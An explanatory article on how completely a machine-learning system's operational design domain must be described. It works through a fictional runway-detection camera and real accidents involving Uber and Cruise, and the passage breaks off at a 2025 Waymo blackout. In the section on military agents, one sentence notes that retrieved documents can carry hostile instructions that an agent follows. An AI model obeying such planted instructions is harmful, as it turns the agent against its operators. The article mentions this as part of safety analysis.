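# How complete a machine-learning system's description of its operating conditions must be, and how to check it for rare and unsafe combinations

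## What a description of operating conditions contains and is used for

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions in which an automated system, or one machine-learning part of it, should work. The ODD of a driverless shuttle might name certain streets, daylight, dry weather and a top speed. The ODD of a program that reads X-rays might name the makes of scanner and the age range of the patients. Every engineered product has such limits, but they matter more for machine learning because a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and someone has to decide which conditions the examples should show. The ODD records that decision, and developers later use it to plan tests, monitor the system in operation and decide when it must stop.

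### Origin in driving, and a second meaning in aviation

The term comes from automated driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which designers intend a system, or one of its features, to function. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The first version, issued in January 2014, used "driving mode" instead. The committee dropped that phrase because it was imprecise and excluded many of the conditions that make up an ODD.

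The example ODDs in J3016 are narrow. One covers a truck that picks up parts inside a geo-fenced sea port and takes them by day along prescribed roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Another covers a vehicle that stays on a military base, drives only in daylight and never exceeds 25 mph. Features at Levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD, while a Level 5 system could drive anywhere on the road that a typically skilled human could. Manufacturers may also limit the ODD for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, so a small ODD does not necessarily mean the technology is weak.

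Aviation has adopted the idea but uses two descriptions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines them in a concept paper with guidance for machine-learning applications, which it describes as a first set of objectives and not yet a definitive rule. The operational domain (OD) covers the operating conditions of the whole system, and the ODD covers those of the machine-learning part, which consists of the trained model and the ordinary software and hardware that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Aircraft engineers already record operating conditions at system level, but in too little detail to guide the choice of training data. For example, an aircraft's OD may mention rain, while the ODD of a camera-based component may also need to cover image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD can have narrower ranges than the OD, such as stricter weather limits.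 Occasionally a range is wider, because training somewhat beyond a limit can improve the model's performance within it.

The automotive and aviation industries use the same terms for different things. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that what carmakers call the ODD corresponds to EASA's OD. ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for automotive development and testing, uses "operational domain" (OD) to mean real-world conditions. In ASAM's terms, an OD that lies outside the ODD means that the vehicle has driven into conditions it was not built for, whereas an aviation engineer would take the same words to mean that the component has tighter limits than the aircraft.

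### A camera that looks for the runway

In a fictional landing system, a camera in the nose of an aircraft takes images during the approach, and a neural network finds the runway in each one. The system's designers describe its operating conditions with six operating parameters. An operating parameter is one dimension of the conditions, with a value that an engineer can record for every approach.

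| Operating parameter | Range in the ODD |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 06:00 to 21:00 |
| Sun angle | 0° to 60° above the horizon |
| Rain | none to 5 mm per hour |
| Runway surface | dry, damp or wet, but no snow or ice |
| Visibility | 3 km or more |
| Approach angle | 2.5° to 3.5° below the horizontal |

Published descriptions of such systems tend to focus on either the geometry or the surroundings. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes the geometry with six numbers, three for the aircraft's position (distance along the track, vertical path angle, lateral path angle) and three for its attitude (roll, pitch, yaw). The vertical path angle ranges from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below the horizontal, and the lateral path angle ranges up to 4 degrees to either side. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a simulation study of automatic landing, instead varies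 the ambient light intensity between 0.2 and 1.2 and the angle of the sun to the runway between −0.1 and 0.6 radians (roughly −6 to 34 degrees). The fictional camera has five parameters for the surroundings and one for the geometry.

Two conditions in the table, a low sun and a wet runway, are each common but seldom occur together. Suppose the sun stands below 10 degrees on one approach in ten and the runway is wet on one in seven. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one approach in seventy. They coincide less often than that because the clouds that wet a runway usually hide the sun. The combination requires a shower that has just moved off and sunlight coming in under the edge of the cloud. The water then reflects the light into the lens, and the painted markings vanish from the image in the glare.

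### The list and the relations

The table is the first layer of a description: a list of parameters, each with its range. Write x₁ to x₆ for the six values on a given approach and R₁ to R₆ for the six ranges. The list admits the approach whenever x₁ lies in R₁, x₂ in R₂, and so on, which makes the ODD a six-dimensional box:

B = R₁ × R₂ × … × R₆

SAE International describes the same logic for cars: a feature works as designed only when all the variables satisfy their design criteria.

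The writers of a box may commit to more than they notice. Werner and colleagues propose a table format for aviation that borrows from ISO 34503, the international *Road Vehicles* standard for specifying an ODD. Each row marks a value as included or excluded, and every combination of included values also counts as included. The designers of the runway camera have therefore committed to it working with a low sun over a wet runway, even if they never discussed that combination, because the two conditions are included in separate rows.

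The format also treats any attribute missing from the table as making no difference to the system, and Werner and colleagues want developers to check that assumption. The camera's table, for example, gives the height of the sun but not its direction, although glare is worst when the aircraft flies towards the sun.

Relations between parameters form the second layer. EASA expects both the OD and the ODD to take account of dependencies, so that the range of one parameter can vary with the value of another. In symbols, the description shrinks from the box B to a smaller set

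D = {x in B : g₁(x), g₂(x), … all hold}

where each g is a condition on two or more parameters together. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of image data for automatic landing, has a real example. Its ODD covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. The pitch range stays the same throughout, from −15 to +5 degrees. The yaw and roll ranges depend on distance, and the approach splits into three segments for that purpose. In the segment from 2,500 m to 280 m, yaw may reach 18.5 degrees to either side and roll 10 degrees. A flat list would have to apply the widest range at every distance, which would admit attitudes that the designers consider inappropriate for part of the approach.

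Some relations exclude combinations of conditions that cannot happen. At an airport 50 degrees from the equator, the midday sun is never lower than about 16.5 degrees (90 − 50 − 23.5), so nobody needs images of noon there with the sun at 3 degrees. Other relations exclude conditions that do happen but that the system cannot manage, such as "no wet runway with the sun below 10 degrees". Both kinds are written as restrictions, but the second kind requires somebody or something to notice the excluded conditions when they arise.

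EASA's definition of an ODD also includes the distribution of each parameter, meaning how often its values occur. Werner and colleagues give this a column of its own, plus another for the sensor that produces the data. The distribution matters because an estimate of how well a model will do on new inputs holds only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the data behind the estimate. Engineers fill in the column row by row, so it can show how often low sun and wet runways each occur, but not how often they coincide. That requires a joint distribution, which belongs with the relations.

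In practice, an ODD may contain less than this. Stefani and colleagues (2026) observe that in aviation it often "comprises a mere list", and they see a gap between such a list and a practical demonstration that a developer has covered it.

### From data collection to handover

Developers first use the description to guide data collection, before a model exists. They divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the validation set to compare versions and choose settings. They hold back the test set until the end and use it to estimate how the finished model will perform on new inputs. EASA wants developers to collect all three sets in accordance with the ODD and keep them independent, with no data in common.

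For the runway camera, that means images from every range in the table. A year of recorded landings might supply thousands of images for each row but only a handful with glare. EASA allows developers to fill such gaps with altered copies of existing images or with synthetic ones from a simulator. Sometimes the available data shape the description instead. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines its ODD for runway detection partly by the constraints of the tool that generates LARD images. Two of its conditions are that the aircraft is within the approach cone of only one runway and that nothing hides the runway from view. A routine approach to two closely spaced parallel runways could violate the first condition.

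A test needs events as well as conditions. A scenario is a sequence of events inside the ODD. In ASAM's illustration, a road with a T-junction and passenger cars is part of an ODD, and it becomes a scenario when someone specifies what the cars do. For the camera, "sun at 5 degrees, runway wet, visibility 8 km" describes conditions. A scenario would have the aircraft leave a shower 4 km out, the sun break through at 2 km, the network stop detecting the runway for three seconds, and the pilot abandon the landing. The same conditions allow any number of other scenarios, including many in which nothing goes wrong, so one successful test at one point of the ODD gives little information about what else can happen there.

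ASAM's intended users depend on the same description for different purposes at this stage. A test engineer needs to know whether a given scenario lies inside the ODD. A data scientist wants to know how often the system will meet that scenario, in order to weight the result, and a safety engineer wants to derive a catalogue of hazardous situations from the text. ASAM also foresees scenarios that deliberately test the boundary of the ODD, to check whether the system reacts properly as it leaves the ODD.

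In operation, engineers use the ODD to decide what to monitor. EASA asks developers to write requirements for monitoring the ODD and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. The camera's approach angle comes from the aircraft's instruments, and a computer can work out the sun angle from the time and the aircraft's position. The runway surface is harder to monitor because no instrument on board measures it, and a report from the airport may predate the last shower. Werner and colleagues discuss the general problem of parameters that reach the model only indirectly, as weather does through an image. Developers must still record these parameters during data collection, even if no sensor supplies them in flight.

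In *Defining the operating environment*, practical guidance for road vehicles, Hawkins divides the safety case into three parts: the vehicle must operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. SAE's automation levels differ on who does the last of these. At Level 3, the system sends a request to intervene and a person takes over. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop, for instance on the shoulder.

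A brief lapse in one parameter does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD, although a table of ranges suggests a sharper boundary. J3016 describes a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving with the help of its map and the car in front, but when they later fade for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. Designers therefore also have to decide how long a lapse the system can handle.

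If developers cannot show that a system is safe within its stated conditions, Hawkins advises restricting those conditions further. The designers of the runway camera could exclude wet runways under a low sun. That would make the description more accurate, but the exclusion helps only if the aircraft recognises the combination in time, and the pilot must then land while looking into the same glare.

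## Why an AI system's reliability depends on a correct and complete description

Suppose the designers of the runway camera collect images for every combination of ranges in their table and test the camera on all of them. They could truthfully report 100% coverage even if the table poorly matched the approaches an airline's aircraft will fly, because that figure measures only how well the data and tests match the table.

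### Three kinds of completeness

Engineers use the word "complete" for three things. Description completeness means that the operational design domain (ODD) names every condition, and every relation between conditions, that matters to safety in the real world. Data completeness means that a data set contains examples from every part of the ODD as written. Test coverage is the share of the ODD, or of its combinations of conditions, that the tests have reached. Data completeness and test coverage are both measured against the ODD, so both can be perfect even when the ODD itself is badly wrong.

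The camera's table, for example, leaves out the sun's direction. Suppose that during data collection the aircraft happened to land towards the west in the mornings and towards the east in the evenings, so the low sun was always behind them. The images cover the lowest sun angles for dry, damp and wet runways, and the camera passes every test. Then the wind changes, and a morning flight lands towards the east, into the sun. The table has the same entries for this landing as for the earlier morning landings, so counting images or tests will not show that anything is missing.

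Research on data quality tends to take the ODD as given. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines completeness as whether the data cover the ODD's combinations, and representativeness as whether they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. Rabe's 2026 dissertation plan, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, adds a minimum number of data points for each scenario. If the ODD leaves out landings into the sun, the camera's images could meet all of these criteria without including any.

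EASA's *Concept Paper* asks subject-matter experts to review whether the operating parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete, and separately asks developers to review their data against the ODD. Developers can quantify the data review, for instance by counting the data points in each part of the ODD, but the expert review depends on what the experts think to check.

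A faulty description can also lead developers to throw away useful data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) lay within the ODD's ranges for position and attitude, and the researchers removed the rest before training. Rabe proposes a similar pruning step, partly to save computation. Pruning is reasonable if the ranges are right, but if a range is too narrow, developers delete images that could have helped the model outside it.

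### Five faults in a description

A description can go wrong in at least five ways, and the camera's table could have all of them:

- A missing parameter. The table has no entry for the state of the painted markings. Tyres leave rubber on the runway where aircraft touch down, and the rubber gradually covers the paint.
- A wrong range. The designers took the rain limit of 5 mm per hour from hourly totals at an airport. A ten-minute burst at 30 mm per hour also produces a total of 5 mm, and during those ten minutes the camera has to look through six times as much rain as the table allows.
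- A missing relation. Nothing in the table links a low sun to a wet runway, the pair that causes the glare.
- Ranges that are too coarse. If the testers divide the sun angle into three ranges of 20 degrees, a thousand images with the sun at 15 to 20 degrees will fill the lowest range, although the glare occurs only below 10.
- Wrong frequencies. The designers assume that the runway is wet on one approach in seven, and the airline then opens a route to a coast where it is wet on half of them. If the camera fails on 0.5 dry approaches per million and on 4 wet ones per million, its overall failure rate rises from 1 to 2.25 per million without any change to the camera.

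The last fault also occurs in medicine. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes imaging systems that are trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Learning methods tend to reach a low overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases, so the overall rate rises when those cases become common.

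Some of these faults are harder to find than others. Weather records can expose a wrong frequency, and dividing the sun angle more finely would expose the empty range below 10 degrees. A missing parameter is harder to find because it leaves no empty cell in the description. Missing relations may be the most common fault. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the ranges of some parameters are quite evident, but the connections between parameters can be almost impossible to define beforehand, especially when they depend on complex processes like the weather. The glare on the runway is an example of such a connection.

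### How an omission passes through every stage

The case for taking the description so seriously rests on four premises:

1. Evidence supports a model's learned behaviour only where data exist.
2. Developers collect their data according to the description.
3. Test results hold only for the conditions that the tests sampled.
4. Monitors watch only what somebody has named.

If all four are true, a condition missing from the description will also be missing from the training data, the tests and the monitors, and no stage of development will reveal it.

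Safety engineers normally rely on several checks in a row, because another check will probably catch a fault that one misses. This works only if the checks fail independently. If data collection, testing and monitoring each miss one hazardous condition in ten, independently of one another, one in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three work from the same list of conditions, and that list omits one hazardous condition in ten, one in ten gets past.

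### What the undescribed part contributes to failure

A simple formula shows how much such an omission can matter. Divide the described conditions into n cells, where a cell is one combination of value ranges, such as "sun below 20 degrees, runway wet, visibility over 8 km". Let pᵢ be the share of all approaches that fall into cell i, and fᵢ the camera's failure rate there. Let u be the share of approaches with conditions that the description leaves out, and fᵤ the failure rate on those. The shares add up to 1, and the total probability of failure on a random approach is

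P(failure) = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ + u·fᵤ

The sum over cells has a precedent in software reliability. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) divides a classifier's inputs into small cells (250 × 250 in its running example), estimates how often inputs will fall into each cell and how often the classifier will get them wrong, multiplies the two estimates for each cell, and adds up the results. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method. The input frequencies form the operational profile, a description of how people will use the software, and a classifier that is reliable under one profile can be unreliable under another. The cells cover the whole input space, but a list of named conditions seldom covers everything that can happen, so it needs the extra term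 u·fᵤ.

Suppose that the camera fails on one in a million of the approaches its description covers, that 0.1% of all approaches involve something the description leaves out, and that the camera fails on 2% of those. These numbers are invented, but 2% is a fairly optimistic failure rate, since it means the camera still succeeds 98% of the time in conditions nobody prepared it for.

Described part: 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 1 failure per million approaches

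Undescribed part: 0.001 × 0.02 = 20 failures per million approaches

Undescribed conditions cause 20 times as many failures as described ones, although they occur in only one approach in a thousand. The camera fails about once in 48,000 approaches, but its test report gives a rate of one in a million. If the developers eliminated every failure in the described conditions, the total would fall from 21 failures per million approaches to 20. Halving the share of approaches with undescribed conditions would reduce it to 11. The two kinds of conditions would cause equal numbers of failures if undescribed ones occurred in one approach in 20,000.

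The undescribed share also includes approaches that seem to fit a cell in the table. The morning landing into the sun appears to belong to a cell with plenty of images, but that cell's failure rate was measured on landings with the sun behind the aircraft. Tests built from the table can therefore estimate the first n terms precisely while providing no information about u or fᵤ.

### Models that generalise beyond their data

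Machine learning is useful only because models can work on examples outside their training set, so an omitted condition need not cause a failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* accounts for this by distinguishing between the data a model has learned from and the inputs it gets right. A model may handle inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble them. To find the full set of inputs on which a model is correct, an engineer would need the right answer and the model's answer for every possible input, so the paper treats that set as purely theoretical.

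The premise is about evidence, though, and it can hold even when the model performs well. The National Academies point out that a learned component has training examples in place of a written functional specification. Nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs, so this specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs. That assumption gives some reason to trust the camera with the sun at 17 degrees if it has learned from images at 15 and 20, but much less reason to trust it with a low sun ahead if every low-sun image has the sun behind.

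In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid use the point about generalisation to argue against written descriptions in general. People describe a domain in terms of roads, rain and markings, but a network works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions it can handle may not match those categories. Their example is a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Similarly, fog that troubles a human driver will not necessarily be as hard for the network. They think a tighter description and more data will at best cover a few more cases, and may create false confidence. They would rather spend the effort on probing the model to find out where it works.

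This is a good reason to doubt any description that its writers never corrected against the model's failures, but a weaker reason to do without a description altogether. In Ryan and McDermid's proposed process, engineers still design the model from a human-written domain, and the probing produces a refined description for the safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid are also unsure how feasible the approach is.

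### Fleets that record everything

EASA wants the data to follow the ODD, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise treats a well-defined and validated ODD as a precondition for sampling the data behind performance requirements. A company with a large fleet could instead collect the data first, recording whatever its vehicles encounter and training on all of it, including conditions that nobody thought to list. It could also test on a random sample of real operation, which would include undescribed conditions in proportion to how often they occur.

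How much this helps depends on the size of the fleet. With the numbers above, 10,000 recorded approaches would contain about ten undescribed ones. The expected number of failures among those ten is 0.2, so there is about an 82% chance that the camera would not fail on any of them. A million recorded approaches would contain about 1,000 undescribed ones and 20 failures, which is enough to notice. Large fleets therefore weaken the premise that data follow the description, probably more for cars than for an aircraft system that has yet to enter service.

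Even then, somebody has to recognise the failures, which in the camera's case requires a second source for the runway's true position. A thousand examples among a million may also have little influence on a model that learns mainly from common cases. According to the National Academies, systems in changing environments must run a continuous loop of detecting something new, collecting data on it, retraining the model and adjusting the rest of the system. A fleet run this way completes its description only after it has encountered the missing conditions. Those encounters do no harm if a pilot flies the aircraft while the camera only records, but they put passengers at risk if the camera is already guiding the landing.

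### Monitors for conditions without a name

Naming a condition in an ODD does not ensure that a monitor can check it, as the runway study shows. The study's ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but its ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the image data include no information about weather or lighting. The researchers altered 2,212 test images with fog, two kinds of blur, noise and changes in brightness, each at three levels of severity, which produced 33,180 altered images. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect any of the changes, including the fog that the ODD excludes.

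However, the premise about monitors does not hold for all of them. Out-of-distribution detectors compare new inputs with the training data and need no list of named conditions. Their weakness, according to the National Academies, is that networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that the training task requires. A detector will miss a difference in any respect that never varied in the training data, such as the direction of a low sun in the camera's images. Developers also cannot check before deployment whether their data varied in every respect that will matter.

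So the four premises do not guarantee that an omission will go unnoticed. A random sample of the system's operation might reveal it, or an out-of-distribution detector might react to it, but either would do so only by chance unless someone designs it to find omissions.

### Incomplete requirements in conventional engineering

One view is that incomplete descriptions are an ordinary engineering problem, and that ordinary methods should be enough to handle them in machine learning. Engineers have always worked from incomplete requirements. No one lists every load that a bridge will bear, and passenger aircraft became very safe without a full account of everything that can happen in flight.

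Ryan and McDermid give two reasons why the conventional approach works. Designers can build physical components for a stated range of conditions, with simple sensors to show when conditions leave that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers did. A pilot who sees glare on a wet runway knows that it is a problem even if no manual mentions it, but the network has no such understanding.

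Engineers also know less about how learned models fail than about how conventional systems do. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a week-long seminar of specialists from aviation, carmaking, machine learning and safety engineering, notes that conventional hardware and software have fault models. These are validated theories that engineers use to decide what to control and what to test. Hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones. An engineer who knows how steel behaves when hot, for example, can say something useful about a temperature that the requirements left out. Learned models have no comparable theory yet, so engineers have less general knowledge to fill the gaps in a description. Testing does not fill these gaps either, because test cases generated from an incomplete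 specification inherit them.

The objection shows that nobody should demand absolute completeness. The seminar's participants agreed that autonomous systems in the real world will always face "unknown unknowns". The report proposes limiting learned components, for now, to functions whose failure people are willing to accept, and using those low-risk applications to gain experience. A runway camera that only advises an attentive pilot might qualify, but one that lands the aircraft by itself would need a far better description.

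### Domains that resist listing

Asking for a complete description conflicts with the usual reason for using machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. If they could write down what a runway looks like in every image, they might not need a network to find it. EASA concedes that no one can codify all the possible backgrounds of an image, and Christensen and colleagues call any operational design domain (ODD) necessarily an approximation.

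The difficulty is manageable for the camera, because a description has to name only the conditions that matter to safety, and most differences between backgrounds presumably do not. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes a similar argument about driving, that tests should cover all the essential scenarios in the design because no one can list every conceivable situation. But someone must decide what is essential, and new vehicles, objects and diseases appear even within the stated domain.

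General-purpose AI models are a harder case, because their developers do not fix the use in advance. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that the risks of such models have been intractable to evaluate because the models have no defined operational envelope and so many possible applications. Most audits examine a model's general properties without considering where it will be used. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving and assessing a model within a chosen application. Confusing two similar names, for example, matters little in a film recommendation but a great deal in a prescription. An ODD limited to one of these uses gives an assessor something definite to examine, although the result does not apply to the other.

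Since Khlaaf wrote, developers have built many such models into agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and sources, and keep a memory of earlier work. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, study agents that help commanders direct their forces. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Three are about describing the system in advance: that testers can divide its possible behaviour into classes, that they can specify its inputs, and that the set of connected tools and services stays fixed.

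Agents weaken all three. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to reassign the main force's screening unit an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who files both under "unit reassignment" might sample only the harmless one. The problem is again that the ranges are too coarse, but the consequences are far worse than those of missing a patch of glare. In another scenario, the agent decides which ships and sensors to consult to fill the gaps in its picture of the sea, so its inputs depend partly on its own earlier choices. In a third, an allied country's system joins the network after certification and brings its own rules of engagement, so a list of connected systems that was correct on the day of approval is now out of date.

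Richard and colleagues infer these difficulties mainly from the properties of agents and testing methods. They ran no experiments, and classified programmes may already have solutions that are not public. Their argument still fits the premises above well, because test results cannot support a claim about inputs that nobody could specify when designing the test.

Richard and colleagues conclude that broad claims about the whole system lack support, but that narrower ones remain possible if the methods mature, for instance that an agent behaves acceptably within a bounded mission and under constraints that software enforces while it runs. Unlike the camera's designers, who cannot stop the rain, an agent's designers can block every tool and data source that is not on an approved list. Content from an approved source is harder to control, because a retrieved document can have the right format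 and still contain hostile instructions that the agent follows. Where no method can supply the evidence, Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which existing test results expire and making a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

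## Accidents and failures in conditions that the design had left out

Gaps like the one in the fictional runway camera example have contributed to real failures. Three of the cases below involve driverless cars and one involves medical screening. Accidents usually have several causes, so it helps to ask of each case what would have changed if the designers had named the missing condition and everything else had stayed the same. The four cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such omissions cause harm.

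### A pedestrian away from a crossing: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had working street lights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

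Uber had limited its tests in the area to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph, and urban and rural roads other than highways. It excluded heavy rain and snow but set no limits on lighting. The drive met all of these conditions. Because Uber's written limits applied to each condition separately, they included every combination of permitted values, even a pedestrian in the dark between two crossings.

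The gap was in the software that predicted where other road users would go. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk.

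This does not mean that the system could not detect people away from crossings. According to the NTSB, it could identify them there, and could even predict that they would cross, based on their measured speed. But it could do so only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one. Each time her class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and started again, as the car's log shows:

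| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
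| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The delay turned an easy stop into one that the system could not make. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the woman had just entered the lane next to the car's. The car was 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s, so it needed to decelerate at about 2.7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 m away and travelling at 19.3 m/s, so it needed about 8.5 m/s².

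At 3.9 seconds: 20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²

At 1.2 seconds: 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. The system therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, which was longer than the time left before the crash.

When a situation required harder braking than these limits allowed, the software did not brake at all for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

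This is mainly a missing relation, one of the five faults a description can have. The system had a class for pedestrians, and its routes included long stretches without a crosswalk, but it had no goal for a pedestrian there. The classes may also have been too coarse, since a person walking with a bicycle could fit two of them, but this is an inference, not an NTSB finding.

Uber almost certainly knew that its vehicles would encounter jaywalkers. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber even trained its operators for this condition on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians, but its software design left the condition out. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

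However, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid her. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one about five months before the crash.

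Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

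Uber also simulated the crash with its own software from September 2018, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. Before resuming road tests that December, Uber had added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, made the software keep an object's history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. With so many changes, the simulation cannot show how much the new goal alone would have helped. The lack of this goal helps explain why the car did not slow down early, but an attentive operator or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have saved the woman anyway.

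### A person under the car: San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, also hit her and then dragged her 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Koopman's 2024 SafeComp conference paper, the published document combines a 109-page legal report, much of it about who told whom what, with a redacted 86-page technical analysis.

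According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. They collided in the adjacent lane, one car length ahead of the taxi. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi's sensors detected the collision, and that the taxi slowed marginally a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. Smart Cities Dive gives the speed at impact as 18.6 mph. At that speed, a vehicle covers a car length of 15 feet in about half a second.

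The taxi then stopped, but started moving again with the woman trapped underneath, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Fox Business reports that Exponent attributed this to three errors: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and was wrong about the taxi's location. The taxi therefore pulled forward when it should have made an emergency stop.

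Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, because the side of the road is usually safer than a traffic lane, but it assumes that nobody is under the car. That assumption is so obvious that designers might never write it down. The fault is again a missing relation, this time between a collision with a pedestrian and the manoeuvre that follows it. A designer could express it as a rule that after hitting a person, the vehicle must not move until somebody has established where that person is.

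An incomplete description explains little about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, and a longer list of conditions would not have given it more time. The incomplete description may explain more about the dragging. Faulty perception was the direct cause, and the rule above would not have helped a vehicle that failed to recognise what it had hit. But engineers who had listed "person under the vehicle" as a condition would have had a reason to test whether the system could recognise a person there. If Cruise did run such tests and they missed the errors, the fault lies with the tests rather than the description.

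Cruise's conduct after the accident damaged the company but did not cause the injury. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits. According to Cruise, the department said, among other things, that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) recounts that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. Disclosure also matters for completeness, because regulators and other developers can add a newly discovered condition to their lists only if they hear about it.

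### Hundreds of dark signals: San Francisco, 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

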